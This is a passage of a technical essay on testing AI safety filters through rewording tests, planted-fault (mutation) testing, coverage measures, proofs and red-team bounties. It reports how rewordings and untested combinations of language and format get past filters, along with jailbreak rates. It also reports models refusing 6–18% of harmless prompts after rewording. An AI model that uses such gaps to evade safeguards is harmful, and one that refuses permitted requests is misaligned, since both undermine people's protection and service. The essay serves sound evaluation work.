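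The rates in *MTTM* are values of v, because the researchers started only from texts that the filter had caught. Google's filter had caught 1,306 of 1,633 abusive texts, so m₀ was 20%. With one of the relations, it let through 19.4% of the altered versions. Its miss rate on all the altered texts would be about 36% if it also missed the altered version of every text it had originally missed, and about 16% if it caught all of those. The study can't narrow this range because the researchers discarded the texts the filter had missed. For Huawei's filter, three of the eleven relations produced no violations on spam, even though the filter had missed 712 of the 1,000 original spam messages.

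An agent guard called ShieldAgent shows the reverse. It changed 12% of its verdicts in one language, the most in the study, yet it got slightly better by the usual measures of error. Its false-alarm rate fell by about five percentage points, and the share of attacks it caught hardly changed.

Some verdicts would also change without any rewording, because many models don't give the same output every time. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured this with a placebo that changed only the spacing of the request. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the guards, changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo and between 12.4% and 14.9% under the English rewordings. Without the placebo, a tester would have attributed these changes to the rewording, though nearly all of them were noise.

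For the attacker claim, the share of requests that get through in at least one wording is more useful, because an attacker can try all the wordings. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured this share for the answers of five older chatbots, not for filters. They gave the models 370 harmful requests, each in a standard wording and four others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the requests in the standard wording and to no more than 14.3% in any of the others. But different requests succeeded in different wordings, and 27.8% drew an unsafe answer in at least one. The average over the five wordings, about 10%, would be closer to the population claim if users chose among the wordings equally often.

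Across the five models, between 5% and 13% of the requests were safe in the standard wording and unsafe in another. Noise doesn't explain this, because when the researchers ran the standard wording five times on two of the models, no request that had been safe became unsafe. Rewording affected harmless prompts just as much, making the models refuse between 6% and 18% of the ones they had answered before.

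### Rewordings that change the meaning

All these figures depend on the rewording not changing whether a request is harmful. If a rewording accidentally makes a harmful request harmless, a good filter lets it through, but the test still records a violation.

When real violations are rare, a few bad rewordings can account for most of the violations a test reports. Say a tester rewords 1,000 requests that a filter blocked, and 50 of them lose their harmful meaning. The filter correctly lets those 50 through. It wrongly lets through 2% of the other 950, or 19. The test counts all 69 as violations, so the observed rate is 6.9%, more than three times the true rate.

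Invalid rewordings are common. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real errors. The most common cause of false violations was a transformation that changed the text too much or too little. In one case, a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which makes the question hard to understand. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 44% of the test cases from the leading automatic methods had a changed meaning or faulty grammar.

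Researchers check in different ways whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. Wang and colleagues had two annotators rate 1,100 altered texts, which scored an average of 4.5 out of 5 for still being toxic. Bassani and Sanchez wrote their subtlest rewordings by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning. Zhou and colleagues used a model to check whether each rewording kept its intent, and dropping the doubtful ones lowered the 27.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro only to 25.9%. Pinneri and Louizos's study had the weakest check. It used the same small model to write the paraphrases and to decide whether they were faithful, and a model that misinterprets a sentence may well rate its own bad paraphrase as faithful.

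Checking the meaning requires a judge, which metamorphic testing was meant to avoid, but the judge has much less to do. In the example above, a person has to read only 69 pairs instead of 1,000. Each judgment is also usually easier, because the person has to decide whether two sentences ask for the same thing, not whether either is dangerous.

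## Tests of the test set with deliberately broken filters

When a filter passes every test, either the filter is good or the tests are too weak to reveal its faults. Mutation testing helps to tell which. The tester plants a fault in a copy of the filter and runs the same tests on the copy. If the broken copy passes too, the tests can't detect that fault, and the original's pass says nothing about whether it has the same one. (Red teams can check themselves in a similar way, by attacking a system with known gaps.)

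### Mutants and the mutation score

*Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed the method for ordinary programs. The tester makes many mutants, which are copies of the program with one small change each. A test set kills a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program; otherwise the mutant survives.

*Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on mutation testing, uses a program that returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b. The program returns a if a < b, and otherwise returns b. Three mutants show what can happen:

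- One mutant checks whether a > b instead. Given 1 and 2, it returns 2, so this test kills it.
- Another always returns b. It survives a test with 2 and 1, where b is the right answer, but a test with 1 and 2 kills it.
- A third checks whether a ≤ b. It behaves differently only when the numbers are equal, and then a and b are the same anyway. No test can kill this mutant, because it is equivalent to the original.

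Equivalent mutants don't count against the tests, so the score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, and people often misjudge them. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of chip design benchmarks, excluded 72 mutants as equivalent after manual reasoning, then ran tests on them. The tests killed 36, so those were not equivalent. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify equivalent mutants. The model was right about 79% of the mutants it called equivalent but found only 47% of the equivalent ones. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95% and 96%.

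Each mutant contains one small fault, but real faults can be complicated. DeMillo and colleagues assumed that tests that uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones, which they called the coupling effect. In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues added the assumption that a competent programmer's wrong program is "close" to a right one. This second assumption is doubtful for filters, because nobody writes a trained classifier line by line, so there is little reason to expect a bad one to be a small change away from a good one.

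*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* uses the term "mutation testing" for a different method. Its seven operators change the prompts and leave the model alone, so it is a kind of rewording test, and a failure counts against the model. The method described here changes the filter and keeps the prompts the same, so a surviving mutant counts against the prompts.

### Twenty broken copies of a filter

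Suppose a company's filter checks both requests and answers, and its test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. The company makes 20 mutants of the filter, each with a realistic fault. It counts a mutant as killed if the test results show that the mutant is worse than the original.

| Planted fault | Mutants | Killed | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict for everything ("safe" or "harmful") | 2 | 2 | 0 |
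| Raised blocking threshold | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Harm category left out of training | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Language left out of training | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Disabled answer check | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortened reading window | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **20** | **14** | **6** |

The score is 70% if none of the mutants is equivalent. The company learns more from looking at why each of the six survived.

The surviving threshold mutant raises the threshold the least and lets through an extra 0.1% of harmful requests. A random set of 1,000 harmful requests has a 37% chance of containing none of these extra requests. The company can enlarge the test set or accept that it won't notice such a small change.

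The surviving category mutant was trained without examples about radiological weapons. The test set has only two such requests, and the mutant blocked both because it had learned enough from other categories. If it misses 40% of these requests, it had a 36% chance of blocking both. At that miss rate, ten requests would almost certainly have exposed it. The two language mutants survived because the test set contains nothing in those languages, so it supports no claim about how well a filter handles them.

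The mutant without an answer check survived because every harmful request in the test set is openly harmful. The request check blocks them all before the model writes an answer, so none of them tests the answer check. The company needs to add innocent-looking requests that lead to harmful answers to the test set.

The last surviving mutant reads only the first 4,000 words of a request instead of 8,000. If the service rejects anything longer than 4,000 words, this mutant is equivalent to the original filter and the score rises to 14 out of 19, or 74%. If the service accepts longer requests, the test set lacks long requests with harmful content near the end.

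The mutation score would be easy to raise without improving the evidence much. Adding five harmful requests in each missing language would kill a mutant that catches nothing in that language. But a filter that blocks all five could still miss up to 45% of harmful requests in that language, at 95% confidence. A mutation score shows whether the tests can detect certain faults, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the filter's miss rate.

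The score also depends on which faults the company thinks of and where it puts them. For example, none of these 20 faults resembles the setting that kept Anthropic's filters from running on contractor traffic.

### How many prompts it takes to kill a mutant

Suppose a mutant misses a random 1% of the harmful requests that the original filter catches. By the same calculation that gave 299 clean items for ruling out a 1% miss rate, about 300 such requests have a 95% chance of including at least one that the mutant misses, and so killing the mutant. For a 95% chance of killing all of 20 such mutants, the company needs about 600 requests.

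Real faults are seldom spread randomly across requests. A mutant might miss every request in a category that makes up 1% of harmful traffic. One request from that category is enough to detect the mutant, so a random sample of 300 requests from harmful traffic has a 95% chance of detecting it. A test set written only for other categories will never detect it, however large the set is.

One newly missed request proves that a mutant is worse only if the mutant is otherwise identical to the original, as it is when the tester just raises the threshold. Other mutants need retraining, which involves random choices, so two filters trained on the same data will disagree about some requests even if neither has a planted fault. The tester then has to show that the mutant makes more errors than chance would explain. If the original misses 2% of harmful requests and the mutant 3%, and their errors are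 unrelated, the tester needs about 3,000 harmful requests, ten times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A single training run may also turn out unusually well or badly, so testers train each version several times. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026), which plants faults in the type of network behind language models, trains the clean and faulty versions with the same five random seeds. It applies a permutation test to the five differences in performance. The test tries all 32 combinations of plus and minus signs on these differences and counts how many give a result at least as extreme as the real one.

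With five pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/32, or about 3%, and the next lowest is over 6%. At the 5% level, a mutant therefore counts as killed only if it does worse in all five pairs. A fault that makes the model worse in 90% of training runs would survive this test 41% of the time. Some mutants therefore survive because there were too few training runs, not because the test set is weak.

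### Do mutants resemble real faults?

The best evidence comes from ordinary software. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. They compared test sets with and without a test that exposed the fault. For 73% of the faults, adding such a test also detected more mutants, which are copies of a program with a small deliberate change. For the other 95 faults, it detected no additional mutants, and for 63 of those the researchers could think of no suitable kind of mutant. Test sets that detected a larger share of the mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after controlling for how much of the code the tests ran.

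Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that this comparison had not controlled for the number of tests. A larger test set kills more mutants and finds more real faults because it is larger. In their data from C and Java programs, the correlation became weak once they held size constant, but the sets with the highest scores still found significantly more real faults than random sets of the same size. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so most of the score came from mutants that had little to do with those faults.

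For filters, this suggests using mutation testing mainly to find gaps in a test set. A score of 74% doesn't mean that the tests would detect 74% of real faults, and a small difference in score between two test sets means very little. Choosing a few relevant faults also makes more sense than using thousands of arbitrary ones. Foster and colleagues describe a system at Meta that plants privacy-related faults that existing tests don't catch, then writes tests to catch them. It produced 571 tests from 9,095 mutants, and engineers who tried the system accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed.

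A filter's developers would probably plant the faults by hand. Andrews (2005) found that hand-planted faults in ordinary programs seemed harder to detect than real ones. If that holds for filters, a low score on hand-planted faults may understate how well the test set detects real ones.

Researchers began to adapt the method to trained models in 2018. *DeepMutation* (2018), presented as an initial exploratory attempt, planted faults in the training data, the training program or the finished model, and tried this on two sets of images. DeepCrime (2021) instead started from mistakes people had made, drawn from developer forums, code repositories and interviews, according to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025). It defined 35 kinds of fault and implemented 24. One removes training data from classes that already have little of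 it, much like leaving a language out of a filter's training.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested how closely such mutants resemble 86 real bugs. They trained each model five times and calculated a killing probability for every test input, which is the share of trainings in which the original model gets the input right and the mutant gets it wrong. They did the same for the real bug and compared the two:

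coupling strength = Σ min(mutant's probability, bug's probability) / Σ mutant's probability

The sums run over all test inputs. If two inputs kill the mutant with probabilities 1.0 and 0.6 and expose the bug with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the coupling strength is 1.0 / 1.6, or about 0.63. A value of 1 would mean that every input exposes the bug at least as often as it kills the mutant.

Mutants with faults planted before training resembled the real bugs significantly more than mutants made by altering a finished model. But Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier finding that altering a finished model is about 150 times faster. For a filter, the closer resemblance favors retraining without a category over scrambling some of the classifier's internal numbers, if the company has the resources. The models in the study had at most 29 layers and did ordinary classification tasks, so the result may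 not apply to filters built on large language models.

### Mutation tests of AI safeguards

No published study seems to have applied mutation testing to a safety filter in commercial use. The closest work deals with AI agents and research systems.

*AgentAssay* (2026) defines mutants for agents, including one that deletes a random instruction from the agent's prompt. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, tested 1,084 mutants of ten systems in which several agents share a job. For example, one mutant of an airline's customer service system removes the rule that the agent answering general questions must not change seat bookings. Because the agents behave somewhat randomly, the researchers ran every test three times on each version and took a majority vote.

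The study compared three ordinary kinds of test set with one designed to exercise every connection and restriction. The best ordinary set detected 72% of the faults when detection required a change in how the agents worked together, but only 56% when it required a forbidden action. Removed restrictions were the hardest faults to detect. The ordinary sets detected between 19% and 28% of them, while the full set detected them all. A customer who asks a general question gets the same answer whether or not the restriction exists, so a test has to attempt the forbidden action. Similarly, a filter without its answer check appears to work until a test produces a harmful answer.

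*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) switched off five protective mechanisms in software that supervises agents. Its 43 tests detected all five faults, but two of the faults each caused only two tests to fail. The paper says that five faults are too few to establish that the tests are adequate.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, came closest to testing a safety filter. They studied BARBICAN, a gateway from their own research group that looks for instructions planted by attackers in what an AI agent exchanges with outside tools. Several checks that need less computation run first, and a small classifier judges the borderline inputs. The test set had 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious.

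In one mutant, the classifier labeled every borderline input malicious, which changed 12 of the 25,000 decisions, all for the better. In another, it labeled every input benign, and the gateway missed 140 attacks it had previously detected. No classifier in that position could have affected more than these 152 decisions. About 97% of the borderline inputs were attacks, and the gateway blocked nearly all of them regardless of the classifier's output.

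The classifier also had a real fault in the software that splits text into pieces for it to read. With this fault, a randomly chosen attack had only a 39% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, which is worse than chance. Fixing the fault raised this to 86% but changed only 55 of the gateway's decisions, 48 of them for the worse. The overall results on 25,000 prompts had not revealed that the classifier was badly broken.

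According to Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, a surviving mutant can therefore have three explanations. The test set may be too weak, the component may be no better than chance, or its verdicts may hardly affect what the system does. In the earlier example, the disabled answer check survived because the test set was weak. But the company would have seen the same result if the answer check had been useless, so it has to find out which explanation applies before it adds more tests.

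Testers also have to define what "disabled" means. When the researchers switched off BARBICAN's classifier and let the borderline inputs continue as allowed, 674 decisions changed. When they left those inputs unresolved, which normally leads to a block, 135 changed. Under the gateway's own fallback rule, 12 changed.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also planted four faults in a simulated filter built from public classifiers and compared three checks for detecting them. The first replaces a classifier's verdicts with constant or random ones and tests whether the system gets worse. The second compares the system's decisions with those of an earlier, working version. The third measures only how well the classifier ranks attacks above benign prompts. The table shows the number of configurations, out of 42, in which each check detected the fault.

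| Planted fault | Replaced verdicts | Comparison with working version | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed scores | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Noisy scores | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| System ignores "benign" verdicts | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Moved threshold | 8 | 15 | 0 |

The ranking check was best at detecting a damaged classifier, but it can't detect a moved threshold, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. A company that tests only how well its filter ranks prompts would not notice if someone raised the threshold so far that the filter blocked nothing.

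## Measures of how much of the input space has been tested

Planting faults reveals gaps in a test set only where somebody thinks to plant them. A coverage measure instead starts from a list of everything the tests ought to exercise and counts how much of it they reach:

coverage = listed items that at least one test exercises / all listed items

Coverage is the share of items on a list that have been tested at least once. The items might be lines of code, harm categories or claims in a company's documentation. Low coverage is easier to interpret than high coverage. It identifies items that have not been tested at all, whereas high coverage may mean only that most items were tested once.

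### Coverage in ordinary software

Zhu and colleagues describe three standard measures. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Branch coverage is the share of the jumps from one part of the program to another, and path coverage is the share of complete routes from start to finish. A program that calculates an average by dividing a total by the number of items has no branches, so one test with two items gives it full coverage by all three measures. The program still crashes when there are no items. In larger programs, full path coverage is usually impractical because 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row make more than a million paths.

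Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined whether test sets with higher coverage find more faults. They drew 31,000 random test sets from the developer-written tests of five Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They measured effectiveness by mutation score, the share of planted faults that a test set detects. Coverage correlated moderately to strongly with effectiveness overall, but larger test sets have more of both. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no more informative than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested parts of a program but should not be a target.

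Holmes later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which disputes this way of comparing test sets. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should not hold size fixed, because size is not an outside influence that distorts the comparison. Developers often write one test per function, so their test sets grow as coverage grows, and large sets with low coverage are very rare in practice. An earlier study of 250 Java projects had found a strong correlation between statement coverage and the detection of planted faults, and adding size to the model did not improve its predictions. The dispute is over how well coverage ranks test sets, and on either view a program with full coverage can still have faults.

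Counting the lines of code that tests run is useless for a safety filter built on a neural network. The network performs the same calculations on every input, so one prompt runs nearly all the code. Testers can instead list the kinds of input the filter receives, the claims its developer makes, or the network's internal states, and count how many of them the tests cover.

### Categories, languages and formats

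A measure of coverage needs to include language, format and length as well as harm category, because a filter can handle a category well in English and badly in Hindi, or well in a short question and badly in a long document. Ten harm categories, 20 languages, six formats and three lengths make 3,600 combinations. Ruling out a 1% miss rate in each one would take 299 items with no misses, or more than a million items in total.

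A pairwise covering array reduces the number of combinations. It is a set of tests in which every pair of values, such as "chemical" with "Hindi" or "code" with "long", appears together at least once. In a small example with four factors and three values each, there are 81 combinations, but nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | Category | Language | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biological | English | Question | Short |
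| 2 | Biological | Spanish | Email | Long |
| 3 | Biological | Hindi | Code | Medium |
| 4 | Chemical | English | Email | Medium |
| 5 | Chemical | Spanish | Code | Short |
| 6 | Chemical | Hindi | Question | Long |
| 7 | Cyber | English | Code | Long |
| 8 | Cyber | Spanish | Question | Medium |
| 9 | Cyber | Hindi | Email | Short |

There are 54 pairs to cover, and each test covers six of them. The array's nine tests therefore cover each pair exactly once, and fewer than nine tests could not cover them all. In the larger example, 200 tests can cover every pair, whereas testing every combination would take 3,600. Fewer than 200 would not be enough, because there are 200 pairings of a category with a language and each test covers only one of them.

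Pairwise testing relies on the assumption that most faults depend on only one or two factors. If a filter fails on every chemical request in Hindi, test 6 will reveal it, but if it fails only on chemical requests in Hindi that are written as code, all nine tests will pass because none of them combines all three. The array contains 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. This coverage may be acceptable for ordinary use if such faults are rare and few users run into them. It is a weak basis for the attacker claim, because an attacker can search for the combinations that the testers skipped.

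Covering a pair is also very weak evidence about its miss rate, since one test without a miss gives an upper bound of 95%. If the company runs the 200-test array 30 times with fresh prompts, it has 6,000 items, including 30 for each pair of category and language. With no misses, the upper bound is about 9.5% for each pair and 0.5% for each category. These bounds assume that all languages are equally common, so the company has to reweight the results to match live traffic.

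The percentage also depends on the list of categories. A test set with prompts in all ten categories has 100% coverage, but if the company splits each category into five narrower ones, the same prompts might cover only half of the new list. A harm that nobody listed doesn't lower the percentage, so testers can't use coverage to estimate how many weaknesses remain undiscovered.

### Documented claims

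A company's own safety claims make a better list, because a test is relevant if it could show that one of them is false. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* presents LEST, a method that works this way. The researchers applied it to claims in the system cards, or published safety reports, of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The claims concerned self-harm, violent and other harmful content, and bias.

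Software extracted 178 statements from the two documents, and three researchers classified 56 of them as safety claims by majority vote. They judged that an outsider could test 29 of these claims by sending prompts to the model. The other 27 consisted of 18 about internal behavior or evaluations that outsiders cannot repeat, six about one component in isolation, and three that no prompt could objectively confirm or contradict.

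The researchers then selected 97 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, and decided which claims each prompt could test. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had a relevant prompt. Those 17 are 30% of all 56 claims, although the prompts came from the same three areas of harm. A benchmark can evidently have a category with the right name but no prompt that tests a particular claim.

An answer to a harmful request would be evidence against 11 of the 29 claims, and nine of those 11 had a relevant prompt. The other 18 need a different kind of check. One of them is that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a model that complied once would only confirm it.

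Claude refused 94 of the 97 original prompts, and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then sent both models 1,836 reworded versions. Three judge models, voting by majority, flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original prompt but answered the reworded one. Human reviewers confirmed 19 of these. In 159 cases the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in most of the others the model had not really complied.

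In a separate sample of 150 rewordings, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with 28% of the rewordings that produced the flagged cases. A tester who checks only the average quality of the rewordings would therefore trust the flagged failures far too much.

The 19 confirmed failures came from 11 of the 167 model-prompt pairs in which the model had originally refused, or 7%. They still contradicted six of the nine claims, because one prompt could test several claims and a single counterexample refutes a claim that a model doesn't do something. The researchers report no observed counterexample to the other three claims but do not call them verified. People reviewed only the cases that the judge models had flagged, so the rest may include more failures.

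Some of the six contradictions depend on how one reads the claim. Anthropic wrote that, on a test for stereotyping, Claude sometimes declined to answer questions it could have answered, but that this did not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. The researchers counted the claim as contradicted because Claude listed ethnic slurs in response to a reworded request. A reader who takes Anthropic's sentence to cover only the stereotyping test would disagree. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims such an answer would contradict, with a kappa of 0.46.

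LEST tests whole models. Under its rules, any claim about a filter alone is untestable, because an outsider sees only the combined behavior of the model and its filters. The filter's developer can observe the filter alone, and could use its written policy as the list. For each rule, including rules about what the filter must allow, the developer would count the prompts that could show a violation. One prompt per rule, the standard in LEST, is enough to find rules that nobody has tested, but supporting the category claim would require hundreds per rule.

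### Internal states

Another approach measures coverage inside the network. DeepXplore, a testing method from 2017, introduced neuron coverage as a counterpart to statement coverage. A neuron is one of the many numbers that a network calculates to produce its answer, and it counts as covered if at least one test input pushes it above a chosen threshold. Researchers have since proposed many variants, such as counting the neurons that go outside the range seen in training.

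In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported that increasing a test set's neuron coverage made it find fewer defects and made its inputs less natural. Most early work on neuron coverage concerned image classifiers. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven neuron criteria on language models, including BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

The researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and added 5,000 slightly altered copies. The alterations made the model err in one version of the experiment and left its answer unchanged in the other. If neuron coverage reveals errors, it should rise much more in the first version, but the difference was tiny. For Llama-type models, the share of neurons outside their usual range rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing copies and by 21.6 with the others. Across all criteria and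 models, the errors added only about 0.3% to coverage. The simplest criterion, at a low threshold, was already at 100% for BERT before the researchers added any copies.

Neuron coverage was better at measuring variety. It correctly ranked three test sets by variety in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the creation of new tests, the number of error-causing inputs rose by less than 5%.

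Most neurons have little to do with safety, which may explain part of this failure. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore ignore most of the network's activity. Their method has four steps:

1. Run about 100 known harmful prompts, the calibration set, through a chatbot and record the activity in its middle layers.
2. Find the 64 directions in which these recordings differ most. Some correspond to recognizable topics, such as violence or self-harm.
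3. Measure how strongly each test prompt activates each direction.
4. Count how many directions, or combinations of directions, the test set activates.

The method has six criteria. One applies pairwise coverage to internal states by counting how many of the 2,016 possible pairs of directions are active together in at least one prompt.

The six new criteria clearly performed better than neuron coverage. When the researchers added harmless prompts, which cannot reveal a miss, to a test set from SORRY-Bench, neuron coverage rose by an average of 21.6%, while the average of the new criteria rose by 0.8%. Adding successful attacks raised the new criteria's average by 7.7%, compared with 5.8% for the same number of ordinary harmful prompts. In another experiment, half of the available prompts were filler, either harmless or reworded duplicates. When the researchers used the new criteria to choose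 half of the prompts, about 70% of their choices were useful. With neuron coverage, only 25% were, which is worse than choosing at random.

But the scores depend on the calibration set. When the test prompts came from harm categories missing from that set, the average score was 25% lower than when the categories matched. A tester who explores a new kind of danger would therefore score lower than one who stays with familiar kinds. The criteria can also credit the wrong prompts. In one case study, the prompt that added most to the pairwise score was a harmless-sounding question about protecting user data from hackers, which activated 276 of the 2,016 pairs.

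Wei and colleagues studied chatbots with 7 to 13 billion parameters, not filters. A filter's developer would have to take the recordings from the filter itself, which outsiders usually cannot do. The method looks useful for choosing a varied set of prompts from a large pool. It doesn't yet provide an adequacy criterion, because nobody has shown that a filter that passes a high-coverage test set misses fewer harmful requests in use.

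### Proof over a region

All the measures so far count individual tested points. A mathematical proof can cover every point in a region, including untested ones. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted such proofs for three toxicity filters they had trained, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

Each filter turns a prompt into a long list of numbers, x, and then calculates a score from it. The last step is

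score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights w and the constant b are fixed after training, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The filter blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold. Because σ increases with its input, the lowest weighted sum gives the lowest score.

The researchers ran 10,000 harmful prompts through each filter and drew a box around the resulting points, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number. The lowest weighted sum anywhere in the box is

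lowest sum = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If even this sum gives a score above the threshold, the filter blocks every point in the box. Suppose a filter takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, with weights 2 and −1 and b = 0, and blocks whenever the sum is positive. If x₁ ranges from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0 to 1.5, the lowest sum is 2 × 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the proof succeeds. If x₂ can go up to 2.5, the lowest sum is −0.5, and the proof fails.

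The proof failed for all three filters, both with a single box and with several smaller ones. The single box contains all 10,000 prompts, so one miss among them is enough to make the proof fail, and each filter gave some of these prompts scores of 0.07 or lower. An ordinary test on the same prompts would have found those misses. The Llama filter had caught all 100 harmful prompts in the set used to choose its threshold, but even with 100 fresh prompts, that result would be compatible with a miss rate of 3%, or 300 misses in 10,000.

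Kezins and colleagues also tried a less strict method. They fitted bell-shaped distributions to the 10,000 points and calculated how much of the fitted distribution lay on the blocked side of the threshold. They call this share certified coverage, which readers could easily mistake for the share of harmful prompts the filter blocks. The table compares the two at the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms.

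| Filter | Harmful test prompts caught (of 100) | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 85 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 80% |

The filter that caught the fewest prompts has the highest certified coverage. A fitted distribution may have the wrong shape and can extend into areas where no real prompt falls. For Llama, 10,000 prompts were too few to fit a full distribution, so the researchers had to use a simpler one that ignores how the numbers vary together. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its certified coverage to 100%, but the filter then flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts.

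Even a successful proof would apply only to prompts whose points fall inside the region. The researchers acknowledge that they built these regions from toxic prompts, so the regions provide no guarantee for requests about biological weapons. New toxic prompts can also fall outside. When the researchers drew a box for the Llama filter from 9,900 harmful prompts and checked 100 others, only 23 fell inside it. The proof also covers only the last step of the calculation, and nothing guarantees that the earlier steps will place a reworded harmful prompt in the same region as the original. When a proof fails, nobody can turn the failing point back into text, so developers don't know which prompt, if any, would produce it.

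If a proof succeeded and a share c of all harmful requests fell inside the region, the filter's miss rate would be at most 1 − c, which is 77% if c is 23%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the developer would have to show that at least 99.9% of harmful requests fall inside the region. That takes 2,995 random harmful requests with none outside it, the same number needed for a test of the filter itself with no misses. The proof would still save work later, because if the developer changed only the weights in the last step, a new calculation with no new requests could show whether the filter still blocks the whole region.

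## Red teaming and bug bounties that find nothing

Attackers look for requests that the developer's tests, lists and proofs do not cover, so developers also pay people to attack their filters. A red team is a group that tries to defeat a system with its owner's permission. A bug bounty offers prizes to outsiders who succeed. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a current example, which offers $300,000 in prizes for getting past the safeguards of leading companies' models. When nobody wins the top prize, a developer can cite that as evidence for the attacker claim, which is that skilled people will fail to get past the filter within a stated amount of effort.

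Red teamers choose each request based on how the filter handled the last one, and they concentrate on whatever looks weak. This makes them much better than random sampling at finding gaps, but it also means the formulas for random samples don't apply. Cunningham and colleagues report about 198,000 attempts on the newest system in their study, with one high-risk find, meaning a technique that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. If the attempts were independent trials, the upper bound on the success rate would be one in 42,000. But an attacker might fail 5,000 times while learning how the filter reacts and then get past it at will.

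### Hours without a find

A simple alternative is to count hours instead of requests. Suppose a red team finds universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, whatever it has already tried. The probability that T hours pass without a find is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound

λ = −ln 0.05 / T ≈ 3 / T

The rule of three also works with hours of testing in place of test items. If 1,000 hours of testing turn up no universal jailbreak, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of finding one is 0.003 per hour, or about one per 330 hours of comparable effort.

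Even at one find per 330 hours, a person who spends a 40-hour week attacking the filter has an 11% chance of success, and a group of ten has a 70% chance. To show that the group's chance is below 5%, the developer would need about 23,400 hours of red teaming without a find.

### Anthropic's trials in 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty on a prototype of Anthropic's filters. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Over two months, they tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report. They submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gives.

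The researchers estimated 4,720 hours from usage logs, calibrated with a survey of participants, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Under the constant-rate model, the bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,580 hours, and the interval for the hours gives a range from one per 1,080 to one per 2,480. The researchers warn that self-reported hours may be too high, which would make the bound look stronger than it is.

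The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A filter that strict should be hard to get past, but Anthropic could not have released it.

A public demonstration followed from February 3 to 10, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants who got past at least one question and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with one that Anthropic considered borderline. The four shared $55,000.

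Although the two systems differed, their outcomes could be consistent with the same jailbreak rate. If the true rate were one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 4,720-hour bounty would still find none 28% of the time. The rate also depends on whose hours are counted. The 13,960 people who tried the demonstration spent over 10,000 hours on it in total, so the one universal jailbreak found could be counted as one per 3,700 hours or one per more than 10,000.

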